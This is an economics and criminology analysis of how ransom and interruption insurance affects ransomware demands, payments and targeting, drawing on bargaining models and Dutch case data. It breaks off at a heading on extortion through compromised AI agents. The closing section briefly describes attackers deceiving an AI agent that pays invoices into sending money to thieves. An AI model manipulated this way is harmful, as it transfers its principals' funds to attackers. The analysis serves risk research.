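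## Working out how an extortionist responds to insurance

An insurer can charge the wholesaler more, inspect its payment settings or refuse its claim, but it has no contract with a criminal who breaks into the wholesaler's computers and demands a ransom. Insurance still changes what the criminal can earn, because it affects both how much a victim is willing to pay and how much it can pay. These two effects can work against each other, so finding out whether a particular policy raises or lowers the ransom takes some arithmetic.

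### Losses that outsiders cause on purpose

*Third Party Moral Hazard and the Problem of Insurance Externalities* (Parchomovsky and Siegelman, 2021) collects examples of third-party moral hazard from liability, health, car and kidnap insurance. An earlier draft, *Moral Hazard Due to Parties Other Than Insureds* (Siegelman and Parchomovsky, 2020), explains that in ordinary moral hazard a careless policyholder fails to prevent a loss, whereas in the third-party kind an outsider usually causes one to collect the money. A few people who cause losses deliberately can therefore do more damage than a slight drop in care among thousands of honest policyholders.

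In an extreme case, some American rehabilitation centres paid brokers to recruit insured opioid addicts, gave them treatment that didn't work, and billed the insurer again when they relapsed. Private insurance claims for treating opioid users rose from $75 million in 2011 to $650 million in 2014, though fraud doesn't explain all of the rise.

Insurance can also make a lawsuit worth bringing. In Siegelman and Parchomovsky's example, a defendant with $10,000 faces a $100,000 claim that has a 10% chance of success. The suit costs $5,000 to bring and $5,000 to defend. Without insurance, the defence uses up half the defendant's money, so the claimant has a 10% chance of collecting $5,000 and loses $4,500 on average by suing. If an insurer pays for both the defence and the damages, the claimant can collect the full $100,000 and gains $5,000 on average.

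Some of those extra lawsuits are a good thing, which isn't true of extortion. In one hospital study that the draft cites, 185 patients suffered a serious injury from their care and only 13 made a claim. If liability cover led suppliers to sue the wholesaler over prices that its agent really had leaked, it would be correcting a similar problem.

The usual remedies for carelessness, such as deductibles, work poorly here because a kidnapper doesn't care how much of the loss the victim bears. Precautions do matter to criminals, but they may only move the crime. If one family builds a higher wall and the kidnapper goes next door, the wall protects that family but doesn't make the street safer. Siegelman and Parchomovsky propose letting members of the public sue people who exploit insurance, for a share of the proceeds. That might deter a dishonest clinic, but a ransomware gang abroad is unlikely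 to appear in court.

*Deterrence by Insurance*, a reply to the theory, analyses outsiders who take precautions of their own to offset an insured party's carelessness. The wholesaler's bank might delay large transfers, for example, but a criminal has no reason to take such precautions.

### The criminal's best demand

*Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand* (Perdikakis, 2026) models how an extortionist responds to insurance. Suppose a criminal has locked the wholesaler's payment records and copied its suppliers' confidential prices. If the wholesaler refuses to pay, it suffers harm *b*, which includes lost trade, fines and damage to its reputation, and the criminal can still sell the stolen data for *s*.

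The insurance has two parts. The wholesaler receives *Mr* from ransom cover if it pays the ransom, or *Mb* from interruption cover if it refuses, to make up for the harm that follows. The criminal names a ransom *r*, which the wholesaler can only accept or reject.

Paying costs the wholesaler *r − Mr* after insurance, and refusing costs it *b − Mb*. It therefore pays if

*r − Mr ≤ b − Mb*

which means that the most it will pay is *b + Mr − Mb*. A criminal who knows all these figures asks for exactly that, unless the stolen data would sell for more. The demand is therefore

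*max(b + Mr − Mb, s)*

If *s* is the larger of the two, the wholesaler refuses and the criminal sells the data.

Each dollar of ransom cover raises the demand by a dollar, and each dollar of interruption cover lowers it by a dollar, until the demand reaches *s*. The table shows the result when refusing would cost the wholesaler $1 million and the data would sell for $0.2 million.

| Cover | Ransom | Insurer pays | Wholesaler bears |
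|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1m | $0 | $1m |
| $0.5m ransom cover | $1.5m | $0.5m | $1m |
| $0.8m interruption cover | $0.2m | $0 | $0.2m |
| $1m of each | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| $0.2m ransom cover and $1m interruption cover | $0.2m | $0.2m | $0 |

Ransom cover by itself is worthless to the wholesaler. The criminal takes the whole $0.5 million, and the wholesaler still bears the same $1 million and has also paid a premium. Interruption cover by itself cuts the ransom by four fifths. It costs the insurer nothing in this attack, because the wholesaler pays the $0.2 million itself. The cover was valuable because it reduced what the wholesaler would lose by refusing to pay. Perdikakis calls this the commitment effect.

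The last row shows the policy that an insurer would choose to sell if criminals could read it. It covers all the harm from refusing to pay and just enough ransom to stop the criminal from selling the data instead. Perdikakis finds that a monopolist and competing insurers would offer the same cover at different prices. Suppose the chance of a successful attack is 5% a year. An uninsured firm then expects to lose $50,000 a year. Competing insurers would charge $10,000 (5% of $0.2 million), while a monopolist could charge at least $50,000. The monopolist's customers would be no better off than without insurance, and the insurer would collect the money that once went to criminals.

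These results hold even if the criminal doesn't have all the bargaining power. If the two sides settle halfway between the most the victim will pay and the least the criminal will take, the uninsured wholesaler pays $0.6 million instead of $1 million. Ransom cover of $0.5 million still raises that payment, to $0.85 million, while interruption cover of $0.8 million still lowers it, to $0.2 million.

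The formula also shows why deductibles and coinsurance, which keep a policyholder careful, can fail against extortion. Suppose the insurer pays up to $0.5 million of a ransom above a deductible of $0.1 million. The demand is still $1.5 million, because the wholesaler bears $1 million of it. A deductible on interruption cover raises the ransom. If the wholesaler with the policy in the last row had to bear the first $0.1 million of its interruption loss, refusing would no longer be free, and the criminal could demand $0.3 million. Coinsurance can raise the ransom even more. If the insurer reimbursed 80% of any ransom, with no limit and no interruption cover, the wholesaler would pay until its 20% share reached $1 million, so the criminal could demand $5 million.

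### A victim that is short of cash

So far we have assumed that the wholesaler can pay as much as it is willing to pay. But a victim has only days to raise the money and may not be able to. Suppose the wholesaler can raise only $0.4 million. Without insurance, the criminal demands $0.4 million, because the wholesaler would refuse a higher demand and selling the data would bring in only $0.2 million.

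Ransom cover raises this ceiling to the victim's own cash plus *Mr*, so with $0.5 million of cover the wholesaler can pay $0.9 million. It is willing to pay $1.5 million, so the criminal demands the full $0.9 million. Insurance has more than doubled the ransom, but the wholesaler's own share is again unchanged.

| Cover | Ransom if the victim has ample cash | Ransom if it has $0.4m |
|---|---|---|
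| None | $1m | $0.4m |
| $0.5m ransom cover | $1.5m | $0.9m |
| $0.8m interruption cover | $0.2m | $0.2m |
| $1m of each | $1m | $1m |
| $0.2m ransom cover and $1m interruption cover | $0.2m | $0.2m |

The fourth row changes most. A policy with $1 million of each kind of cover doesn't change the ransom a rich firm pays, but it raises the ransom a cash-poor firm pays from $0.4 million to $1 million. The policy makes the cash-poor firm able to pay more without making it more willing to.

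A firm with even less cash may gain from ransom cover. If the wholesaler had only $0.1 million, it couldn't match what the criminal would get by selling the data, so it would suffer the $1 million of harm. With the policy in the last row, a payment of $0.2 million prevents that harm, and the criminal earns no more than the sale would have brought.

### When the criminal cannot see the policy

All these demands depend on the criminal having read the policy. Some ransomware groups search for it once they are inside a victim's network, but others have to guess. Security specialists advise firms not to store a digital copy.

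If criminals can't see a policy, the insurer can't use it to influence their demand, so it takes the usual ransom as given and sells enough cover to pay it. Criminals set their demands by the cover they expect victims to have. If they expect $0.7 million of ransom cover, they demand $0.7 million. Insurers see those demands and sell $0.7 million of cover, which confirms the criminals' expectation. The same reasoning applies to $0.3 million or $0.9 million. Perdikakis shows that any figure from *s* to *b* can be self-fulfilling in this way, and that interruption cover is complete in every case.

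| | Ample cash | $0.4m in cash |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance market | $1m | $0.4m |
| Insurance that the criminal can see | $0.2m | $0.2m |
| Insurance that the criminal cannot see | $0.2m to $1m | $0.2m to $1m |

If firms have ample cash, criminals never do better with an insurance market than without one, even when they cannot see a firm's policy. Firms do at least as well as they would without the market. This includes firms that stay uninsured, because a criminal who can't tell them from insured firms makes the same demand of both.

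Cash limits reverse this result if the usual ransom is more than a firm could pay alone. For example, if the usual ransom settles at $0.7 million and the wholesaler has $0.4 million, criminals collect $0.7 million instead of $0.4 million. A wholesaler without insurance would face the same $0.7 million demand, be unable to pay it, and suffer $1 million of harm. At a 5% chance of attack, being uninsured would cost it an expected $50,000 a year, compared with $20,000 before anyone sold insurance. A monopoly insurer can base its premium on this larger expected loss, so its customers end up worse off than before insurance was sold, even though they are fully covered. Even competing insurers would need to charge $35,000 to meet their claims. If the usual ransom settles below $0.4 million instead, firms gain and criminals lose.

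Nothing in the model pushes the ransom towards the low end. A monopolist insurer, like the criminals, earns more when ransoms are higher, because firms dislike large losses and will accept a rise in premium that exceeds the rise in expected claims.

A partial chance of discovery narrows the range. If criminals find the policy with probability *k*, the highest ransom that can sustain itself, for firms with ample cash, is

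*ks + (1 − k)b*

This comes to $0.6 million if they find it half the time and $0.28 million if they find it nine times in ten. A firm with good interruption cover should therefore want the criminal to know about it, contrary to the usual security advice. But the advice is right for a firm with a badly designed policy. If the wholesaler has only $0.5 million of ransom cover, a criminal who thinks it is uninsured demands $1 million instead of $1.5 million, and the wholesaler bears half of it.

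### Capping ransom cover

Regulators could remove the high ransoms by limiting how much ransom cover insurers may sell. Perdikakis recommends a cap close to *s*, the resale value of the stolen data, and no higher than what the firm could pay without insurance. For the wholesaler with $0.4 million in cash, a cap of $0.4 million stops criminals from gaining from insurance, and a cap of $0.2 million keeps the ransom at $0.2 million whether or not the criminals can see the policy.

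The cap works only if interruption cover stays generous. Suppose the insurer offers $0.2 million of ransom cover but only $0.3 million of interruption cover. If the criminal knew these terms, a wholesaler with ample cash would pay up to $0.9 million, so the cap would achieve very little.

A ban on ransom cover is a cap of zero, and in this model it has no advantage over a cap at *s*. With full interruption cover and no ransom cover, the wholesaler refuses every demand. The criminal sells the data for $0.2 million, as much as it would earn under the cap, while the insurer pays $1 million for the interruption instead of reimbursing a $0.2 million ransom. The insurer could avoid this by reducing the interruption cover to $0.8 million, but the wholesaler would then bear the $0.2 million itself. Perdikakis concludes that the model supports limits on ransom cover but doesn't justify a ban.

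Setting the cap would be difficult. The resale value of stolen data and the amount of cash on hand both vary from firm to firm, so a single figure in a statute would fit few of them. A cap below *s* has the same drawback as a ban. State-backed attackers make the cap even harder to set because they may value the disruption itself, in which case *s* includes more than a sale price.

A cap might nevertheless help for a reason outside the model. In the model, the insurer commits to its terms before the attack, but a real insurer could change its mind afterwards. Suppose the wholesaler has the policy in the last row of the tables and the criminal demands $0.9 million. The wholesaler is willing to refuse, but refusal would cost the insurer $1 million, so the insurer would save $0.1 million by offering to reimburse the whole ransom. A criminal who expects this can ignore the policy's written limit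 and ask for almost $1 million. A legal cap would forbid the insurer from making that offer, so the wholesaler's refusal would be believable again.

### Why another model reaches the opposite result

In a 2021 model by Anirudha Balasubramanian, insurance always leads to higher ransoms and more criminals. Perdikakis attributes the difference to how the policy is written. Balasubramanian's policy pays the same amount whether the victim pays the ransom or suffers the interruption.

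If that amount is *M*, the most the victim is willing to pay is *b + M − M*, which is *b*. The cover has no commitment effect, because it makes paying and refusing cheaper by the same amount. But it still adds *M* to the victim's cash. The wholesaler with $0.4 million could pay $0.7 million if it had $0.3 million of such cover, and $1 million if it had $0.6 million or more. Such cover can therefore only raise the ransom, up to a limit of *b*.

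This is why Perdikakis advises insurers not to pool ransom and interruption losses under a single limit. A policy with separate limits can lower ransoms only if its interruption insurance covers most of the harm, and some harm is hard to insure. Suppose $0.3 million of the wholesaler's $1 million is damage to its reputation that no insurer will cover. The ransom then can't fall below $0.3 million, and every dollar of ransom cover goes to the criminal. Real policies probably lie between the two models. Cartwright, Cartwright and colleagues (2023), in *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision*, likewise identify ways in which insurance encourages victims to pay and ways in which it discourages them.

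Balasubramanian's *Data, digital risks, and financial markets* (2022) proposes capping the relevant sublimit, as Perdikakis does. Someone who doubts that insurers will ever cover interruption fully therefore has at least as much reason to favour a cap as someone who accepts Perdikakis's optimistic result.

Breig, Mezzetti and Vakhitova (2024), in *Pre-Analysis Plan for Insurance Sophistication and the Threat of Attack*, designed a laboratory game that tests the effect of extra cash. One player is the attacker and two are possible victims, each with a random budget of $1 to $24 and data worth $36. The attacker demands a ransom from one of them, and gets $6 if that victim refuses or can't pay. The attacker knows whether insurance was offered but not who bought it. "Naive" insurance raises an attacked victim's budget to $36, and only players who start with at least $18 can buy it. "Sophisticated"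 insurance raises it to $18, and only players who start with $9 to $17 can buy it.

The best demand can be worked out from these rules, assuming that everyone who can buy the insurance does so:

| Insurance on sale | Best demand | Share of victims able to pay | Attacker's average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15 | 42% | $9.75 |
| Naive | $36 | 29% | $14.75 |
| Sophisticated | $18 | 67% | $14.00 |

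Naive insurance more than doubles the attacker's demand, and fewer victims recover their data. Sophisticated insurance, a smaller policy, is better for victims because it raises the demand only slightly and lets many more of them pay. Both types increase the attacker's income by over 40%.

The game resembles Balasubramanian's model more than Perdikakis's, because an insured victim keeps the extra money even if it refuses to pay. The game therefore cannot test whether interruption cover lowers demands. These figures are also predictions for players who calculate well, which real attackers may not do. *Insurance Sophistication and the Threat of Attack* (Breig, Mezzetti and Vakhitova, 2025) reports that the experiment finished in June 2024.

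### What the model leaves out

Perdikakis assumes that criminals know exactly how much harm they can do and that they keep their word once a victim has paid. Both assumptions are rough. If there were a 20% chance that the criminal would take the money and do the damage anyway, an uninsured wholesaler that cared only about average outcomes would pay no more than $0.8 million.

The model also gives insured and uninsured firms the same chance of attack, so criminals don't choose their targets. A firm with the policy in the last row of the tables yields $0.2 million, while an uninsured firm with ample cash yields $1 million. If criminals could choose, they would therefore avoid the insured firm and attack the uninsured one, just as they would with the higher wall. But firms with only ransom cover would attract them.

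The basic model fixes the number of attacks, but Perdikakis considers a version in which criminals enter the business only if they expect to cover their costs. When victims have ample cash and criminals can read the policy before naming a ransom, a well-designed policy reduces both the ransom and the number of criminals. At a 5% success rate, the average income from attacking a firm falls from $50,000 to $10,000, so anyone whose costs lie between those figures stays out. This version doesn't cover firms that are short of cash. If insurance raised the ransom such firms could pay, it would probably draw in more criminals by the same reasoning.

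The model has a calculating criminal but leaves out the victim's own care, which is its most serious omission. *Deterrence, Backup, or Insurance*, by Yin, Sarabi and Liu, lets a firm spend money both on keeping attackers out and on backups that help it recover. But when it adds an insurer, it assumes the attacker doesn't adapt.

Full interruption cover is the best defence against high ransom demands, but at a flat premium it leaves a firm with little reason to keep intruders out. Suppose an uninsured wholesaler takes strong care, so that 1% of attacks succeed, and pays a ransom of $1 million when one does. After buying the policy in the last row, it stops taking care, and 5% of attacks succeed at $0.2 million each. A criminal still earns $10,000 per attempt on average, but five times as many attacks succeed. A deductible on the interruption cover would restore some of the wholesaler's care,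 but it would also raise the ransom. The insurer can avoid that trade-off only by verifying the wholesaler's precautions and charging more if they are missing.

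## Checking the attacker model against ransomware cases

The bargaining model's predictions can be tested against real ransomware cases. If firms have enough cash, Perdikakis expects insured and uninsured victims to pay equally often, and uninsured victims to pay more when they do. Critics of cyber insurance, by contrast, think that insured victims pay more often and in larger sums, and that criminals seek them out and open with higher demands.

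Some of those four claims could be true while others are false. A criminal's average income from an attempted attack on a firm is the chance of getting in, times the chance that the victim pays, times the amount it pays. If insurance doubled the usual payment but halved the share of victims that paid, criminals would earn no more than before, yet a study of completed payments alone would show a doubling.

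The most useful figures come from the Netherlands. *Ransomware Economics*, a 2023 study by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, combined attacks that organisations reported to the Dutch police from 2019 to 2022 with attacks that one incident-response firm handled. Such firms investigate break-ins, help restore systems and often negotiate with the criminals. Removing duplicates left 481 successful attacks, and the researchers could establish whether the victim had insurance that covered ransomware in about 90% of them.

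### Do insured victims pay more often?

The raw figures suggest they do. The last row of this table is calculated from the study's totals and counts every refusal as a payment of zero.

| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 75 | 307 |
| Victims that paid | 33 (44%) | 75 (24%) |
| Average payment by those that paid | €708,105 | €133,016 |
| Average income per attack | €312,000 | €32,000 |

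An insured victim was worth almost ten times as much to criminals as an uninsured one. But larger organisations are much more likely to buy cyber insurance, at least in Britain, and they can afford larger ransoms. To separate the effect of insurance from such differences, Meurs and colleagues used a hurdle model, which first estimates whether a victim pays and then how much the paying victims pay. Both steps control for the victim's revenue, the state of its backups, whether the criminals stole data, the year, and whether the case came from the police, the incident-response firm or both. They fitted the model to the 382 attacks for which they had all this information.

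With these controls, insurance no longer predicted whether a victim paid. Insured victims had about 21% lower odds of paying (coefficient −0.23), but a difference at least that large would arise by chance 61% of the time if insurance had no effect (p = 0.61).

This result is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from a two-thirds cut in the odds of payment to almost a doubling. For a victim with a 24% chance of paying if uninsured, insurance could have lowered that chance to as little as 10% or raised it to as much as 38%. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect of insurance, though it could detect very large effects such as that of backups. Victims with fully recoverable backups had odds of paying about 27 times lower than victims with none.

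Controlling for the incident-response firm may also remove part of the effect of insurance from the estimate. Insurers often supply such a firm as part of the policy, and about 52% of this firm's clients paid the ransom, compared with 21% of the victims who appeared only in police files.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of insured victims and 20% of uninsured ones hire an incident-response firm, and that insurance has no other effect on them. At the payment rates above, 46% of insured victims and 27% of uninsured ones would pay, a gap close to the real one. The hurdle model would still show no effect of insurance.

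Whether insurance caused that gap depends on why the firm's clients pay so often. Meurs and colleagues mention two possible reasons. The firm guides victims through paying, which could make them more willing to pay. But victims may also be more likely to call in experts when recovery looks difficult, and such victims might have paid anyway. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

A follow-up, *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025), divided each attack into stages, from the criminal's willingness to negotiate to what happened after payment. It found no significant effect of insurance on whether the victim negotiated, was offered a discount, or paid. The study reused the same 481 attacks, so this is not independent confirmation. It also analysed 237 negotiation transcripts from 23 criminal groups, but those don't record whether the victim was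 insured.

The follow-up may miss even more of insurance's effect on payment than the original did, because it controls for whether the victim negotiated. Negotiating was one of the strongest predictors of paying, and victims with an incident-response firm were far more likely to negotiate. Insurance could therefore lead to payment through the firm and the negotiation without showing up in the estimate. The researchers conclude that insurance works mainly indirectly, by bringing in these firms.

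People who work on ransomware disagree too. MacColl and colleagues interviewed 65 specialists between September 2021 and February 2022, then held a workshop with 49 participants. They found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay ransoms. Almost all the interviewees who discussed the matter said insurers don't tell victims whether to pay. However, 30 of the 65 interviewees worked in the insurance industry, which critics had accused of financing crime.

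The best-known counterexample is a 2019 attack on Lake City, Florida. ProPublica reported that the city's insurer had recommended paying the ransom, and a city spokesperson said the insurer had made the decision. Someone directly involved told MacColl and colleagues that the advice had come from an outside lawyer and that the insurer had attended none of the meetings where the decision was made. Even if that account is right, the insurer may have influenced the decision, since insurers often choose the lawyers and negotiators who advise their customers. MacColl and colleagues accept that an insurer's preferences could reach the victim this way.

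An insurer can also influence the decision by agreeing to reimburse the ransom. Many policies require the insurer's written consent before the victim pays, but consent seems easy to get. One American broker had never seen an insurer object to a client's decision to pay, leaving aside payments that might break sanctions. Another said a client's refusal to pay could cost the insurer a lot more money.

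But insurance can also help a victim resist paying the ransom. It covers lost business and provides specialists to restore systems, which gives the victim time to look for alternatives. A director of a recovery firm said that victims became less likely to pay if they delayed the decision by even a few days. The 2025 Dutch study likewise found that longer negotiations ended in payment less often, but the delay may not be the cause, because a negotiation can also run long when the victim was never going to meet the price.

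*How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* tries to reconcile these views. It combines interviews with 65 professionals, apparently the same ones, with data from a British government survey on security breaches. The professionals disagreed on whether insured victims were more likely to pay, and Nurse (2023), a co-author, reported the same disagreement in a presentation. The paper argues that both sides can be right, because insurance's effect on payment depends on how badly the attack interrupts the business, how hard the systems are to restore and whether the criminals have stolen sensitive data. A victim with good backups and interruption cover may not need to pay to unlock its files, but the criminals can still publish any customer records they stole.

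The effect of insurance may also have changed over time. According to MacColl and colleagues, the negotiation firm Coveware reported that 41% of its clients paid ransoms in 2022, down from 76% in 2019. One workshop participant recalled that companies had once paid well before they ran out of other options. Insurers tightened their terms during those years, but police forces also became more active and firms improved their defences, so we can't attribute the fall to insurers alone. Coveware also has a commercial interest in showing that its clients often avoid paying.

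Insured victims in the Netherlands paid more often, but the evidence doesn't show that insurance was the reason. It therefore doesn't refute Perdikakis's prediction of equal payment rates, although the test was not demanding.

### Do they pay larger ransoms?

The evidence is stronger on the size of payments. Among Dutch victims that paid, insured ones paid about 2.8 times as much as comparable uninsured ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.6 to 4.9 times, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The raw averages differ by a factor of 5.3, so the other characteristics in the model, such as revenue, account for only part of the difference.

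This contradicts Perdikakis's prediction that insured victims pay less. But that prediction assumes firms have enough cash, and many victims probably don't. MacColl and colleagues note that a small organisation's policy limit tends to be much higher than its cash reserves. In the bargaining model, insurance can raise the ransom such a firm pays.

Meurs and colleagues offered a similar explanation in 2025. The effects of the two kinds of cover on whether the victim pays may cancel out, but both kinds increase the amount the victim can afford to lose. This would explain why insurance had no visible effect on how often victims paid but a large effect on how much they paid.

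Another possibility is that victims bargain less hard with an insurer's money. Meurs and colleagues considered this in 2023, but pointed out that such moral hazard should also lead more victims to pay, which they didn't find in their model. They suggested that ethical objections or incomplete cover might explain the mismatch. If a policy pays only part of the ransom, some firms may still refuse on principle, while those that do pay may bargain less hard over the price.

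Insurance also may not be the cause. Organisations that depend heavily on their computers have more reason to buy cyber insurance and would lose more by refusing to pay. The model controls for revenue, but a hospital and a building contractor with the same revenue may differ greatly in how long they can work without their systems. A better study would compare victims with similar expected losses per day of downtime.

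Comparing only the victims that paid creates a subtler problem. Suppose ten uninsured victims pay, five of them €20,000 each and five €200,000 each, for an average of €110,000. If insurance helps the first five recover without paying and changes nothing for the others, the average payment rises to €200,000, although no victim pays more and criminals earn €100,000 less in total. A similar effect could account for part of the 2.8, because insurers' experts may be best at resolving the simpler attacks.

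The raw data also include only 33 insured victims that paid, and ransoms vary enormously. Across all victims that paid, the average ransom was €431,002 and the median was €35,000. Thirteen victims with fully working backups accounted for nearly two fifths of all the money in the data set, so a few exceptional cases can shift an average a lot. The researchers also had to leave out attacks for which they lacked information. Because the records were sensitive, only one person classified them, so nobody could independently check for mistakes.

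Insurers' habits may have changed since those attacks. MacColl and colleagues heard that some claims handlers had begun to withhold consent until negotiators had brought the ransom down. LockBit, one of the largest ransomware groups, complained in a ransom note about "sneaky" insurers that disrupt negotiations and never pay the maximum in the contract. LockBit wrote the note to pressure victims, so it is poor evidence of how insurers usually behave, but it suggests that at least some resist.

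Ransoms have grown, but the recent figures don't measure how much insurance contributes. The average ransom payment in Coveware's data rose from $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 to $1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025, according to the 2025 study. The study also cites the insurer Coalition, whose average ransomware claim was $292,000 in 2024. The two averages aren't comparable, because Coveware's includes only ransoms that victims paid, while a claim can include recovery costs and lost income even if no ransom was paid.

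Neither company's figure separates insured from uninsured victims. An insurer's claims files can't supply that comparison, since everyone in them has insurance. A negotiation firm might be able to, but it would have to record each client's insurance cover and publish the results by client size. Both companies also have a commercial interest in their figures, because high ransoms make negotiators and insurance look more necessary and low payment rates make their services look effective.

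The Dutch study is therefore the main evidence that insured victims pay larger ransoms. It shows a substantial difference that revenue, backups and data theft don't explain. How much of that difference insurance causes remains uncertain, and the follow-up can't resolve this because it uses data from the same attacks.

### Do criminals ask insured victims for more?

The figure of 2.8 describes the ransoms that victims paid, as the research network GÉANT correctly reports in *University of Twente Maps Decision-Making Process for Ransomware Victims*. It does not mean that criminals demanded 2.8 times as much from insured firms, since a victim could pay more because the opening demand was higher, because it won a smaller discount, or both.

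In the 2025 study, insured victims were about as likely as others to be offered a discount, but their discounts were smaller. The coefficient was −0.11 on a base-10 log scale, which means a discount about 22% smaller for the same opening demand. If a criminal demanded €1 million and would have taken €500,000 off for an uninsured firm, an insured firm would get about €388,000 off. It would pay about €612,000, or 22% more than the uninsured firm.

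That is far less than a factor of 2.8. If both estimates are right, smaller discounts explain only a little of the difference in payments, and higher opening demands are a plausible explanation for much of the rest. But this inference combines estimates from two separate models, and neither Dutch study tests whether insured victims received higher opening demands. The second study recorded opening demands, but used them to help explain later stages of the negotiation. The 2023 study cites earlier research that lists insurance among the factors affecting demands and willingness to pay, without giving the size of its effect on demands.

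The finding on discounts is also less certain than the one on payments. Its p-value is 0.039, just below the usual 0.05 threshold, and the researchers tested insurance at four stages of the negotiation. If insurance had no effect at any stage and the tests were independent, the probability that at least one p-value would fall below the threshold by chance would be about 19%.

The evidence is much clearer that some criminals look for insurance policies once they have broken in. In a training manual that leaked in 2021, Conti, a large ransomware group, told members to search a victim's files for words such as "insurance," "policy," "underwriting" and "endorsement," and to copy what they found. MacColl and colleagues recount that the group's chat logs, leaked the following year, confirmed that it used this tactic.

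The security company NCC Group examined more than 700 ransomware negotiations from 2019 to 2021 and concluded that a stolen insurance policy severely limits a negotiator's options. Several specialists MacColl and colleagues interviewed had also seen criminals use stolen policies as leverage. Perdikakis cites a 2025 study in which Cong and colleagues analyzed negotiation transcripts and found that the more sophisticated ransomware groups scan a victim's network for insurance policies before naming a price.

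A copy of the victim's insurance policy would help a criminal negotiate, because a victim cannot convincingly plead poverty when the criminal knows it is insured for $1 million towards a ransom. The policy probably matters most when the victim is small, because the limit may be far higher than any sum the criminal could infer from the victim's bank balance.

These sources show that the practice exists but not how common it is. MacColl and colleagues could not determine how often criminals succeed in stealing a policy. They also found that a victim's annual revenue seems to be the biggest factor in the ransom demand, and criminals can look up revenue in a commercial database. A firm that hides its policy may therefore still face a high demand based on its revenue.

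Attackers who know a victim is insured may still bargain. In the 32 Conti negotiations among the transcripts, the average discount was about 41%, compared with 22% for a rival group, Akira. The transcripts don't show which victims were insured or whether Conti had found their policies, so it may have offered its discounts mainly to uninsured victims. The transcripts, which criminals' leak sites made public, are also not a random sample of negotiations.

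A better test would compare insured victims whose policy the criminals found on the network with insured victims who kept theirs elsewhere. If the two groups had similar revenue and cover, a difference in ransom demands would show the effect of finding the policy. This would avoid comparing insured with uninsured firms, which differ in other ways. The groups might still differ in how well they protect their files, but insurers and incident-response firms could adjust for that using the security information they already collect. The Dutch data don't record whether the criminals had found a policy.

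There is good evidence that criminals sometimes use insurance policies to set or defend a ransom demand. The Dutch studies don't estimate how much this adds to the average demand, and the reports from negotiators describe the tactic without measuring its effect.

### Do criminals attack insured firms more often?

A list of victims can't answer this question without information on the firms that escaped attack. Of the Dutch victims whose insurance status was known, about 20% were insured. What that implies depends on how many comparable firms had insurance:

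| Share of comparable firms with insurance | Risk of attack for an insured firm, relative to an uninsured one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 times as high |
| 20% | About the same |
| 30% | A little over half |

The calculation also assumes that insured and uninsured victims are equally likely to appear in the data. That may be wrong, because some insurers expect victims to notify the police before they will reimburse a ransom, and many provide an incident-response firm. Both practices would make insured victims more likely to appear, even if criminals attacked the insured no more often than the uninsured.

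Firm size also complicates the comparison. The 2025 study cites an estimate that about 1.3% of large Dutch companies and 0.6% of medium-sized ones suffer a ransomware attack each year. Suppose the two groups are equally numerous, and half of the large companies but only a tenth of the medium-sized ones have insurance. Insured companies would then face a risk of about 1.2% a year and uninsured ones about 0.85%, even if attackers ignored insurance when choosing targets.

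The way criminals find victims gives some reason to doubt that they target insured firms. MacColl and colleagues describe the usual methods as opportunistic. Criminals send malicious emails in bulk, scan the internet for poorly protected remote-access systems, or exploit a known software flaw wherever they find it. At that stage they often know little about the organisation, let alone its insurance.

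Some criminals buy access from brokers who have already broken into a network. These brokers' advertisements typically list the victim's country, industry, revenue and number of devices, along with the type of access and the price. MacColl and colleagues found one advertisement that mentioned cyber insurance, but saw no sign that this was common. If buyers cared a great deal about insurance, sellers would probably advertise it more often, although a broker may not have searched the victim's files thoroughly enough to know whether the victim was insured.

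Criminals could still choose insured victims after breaking into their networks. A group may have access to more networks than it has time to exploit, and could attack the insured ones first. In a 2021 interview, a member of the REvil group called insured victims "one of the tastiest morsels." Some specialists also suspected that criminals who attacked insurance companies would use the stolen customer lists to pick their next targets. These are plausible reasons to worry, but a criminal's boast and a suspicion don't show how often criminals choose victims because they are insured.

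MacColl and colleagues found no firm public evidence that criminals regularly seek out insured organisations. But their interviews ended in early 2022, and automated tools could since have made it easier to search many networks for insurance policies before choosing a victim to extort.

Comparing insured with uninsured firms would also miss any extra attacks on uninsured firms that criminals assume are insured, so researchers need to compare places or periods as well. In 2021, the insurer AXA stopped offering new policies in France that covered ransom payments. Researchers could compare attacks on French firms with attacks on similar firms in neighbouring countries, before and after this change. But AXA was only one insurer, and criminals may have kept assuming that French firms were covered.

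## Identifying which attacks on AI agents insurance could reward

The reasoning about ransomware applies to only some attacks on AI agents. A ransomware victim has to decide whether to pay, and insurance can affect that decision. A thief who deceives an AI agent that pays invoices doesn't need the victim to decide anything, because the agent sends the money itself.

To find out which, take two firms with the same agent, assets and precautions, only one of which has insurance, and ask whether an attacker could earn more from the insured one. If not, insurance can reward the attack only by making firms less careful. For the wholesaler, the answers are:

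| Attack | What limits the attacker's gain | Does cover change the gain if precautions stay the same? | What the attacker must know about the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft through a deceived agent | How much the agent can send | No | Nothing |
| Extortion after compromising the agent | What the victim is willing and able to pay | Yes, up or down | The limits for ransom and for interruption |
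| Claim manufactured by the firm's owner | What the insurer will pay | Yes, there is no gain without it | The owner already knows the terms |
| Claim manufactured by a supplier or customer | What the firm and its insurer can pay | Yes, most of all if the firm has few assets | Whether liability cover exists, and roughly how much |

### Theft through a deceived agent

A thief who tricks the agent into sending $10 million gets the same amount whether an insurer later replaces the money or the suppliers go unpaid. In the invoice case, thieves would take an average of $100,000 a year if the wholesaler takes strong care, and $500,000 if full cover at a flat premium has led it to take none. The whole increase comes from the missing precautions, so an uninsured firm that dropped them to save money would be just as attractive to thieves.

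Trying a forged invoice on a firm's agent is probably easier than finding out whether the firm is insured, and a thief would learn much more from it. A thief might still use insurance to guess which firms are careless. Insured firms may be the careless ones if insurers don't check precautions, but if insurers do check, the thief would do better to target uninsured firms.

Researchers could test this explanation by comparing insured and uninsured firms that have the same payment limits and approval rules. If the explanation is right and insured firms report more thefts overall, that gap should disappear in this comparison. If it remains, either thieves are responding to the insurance itself or insured firms are reporting a larger share of their thefts.

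### Extortion through a compromised agent

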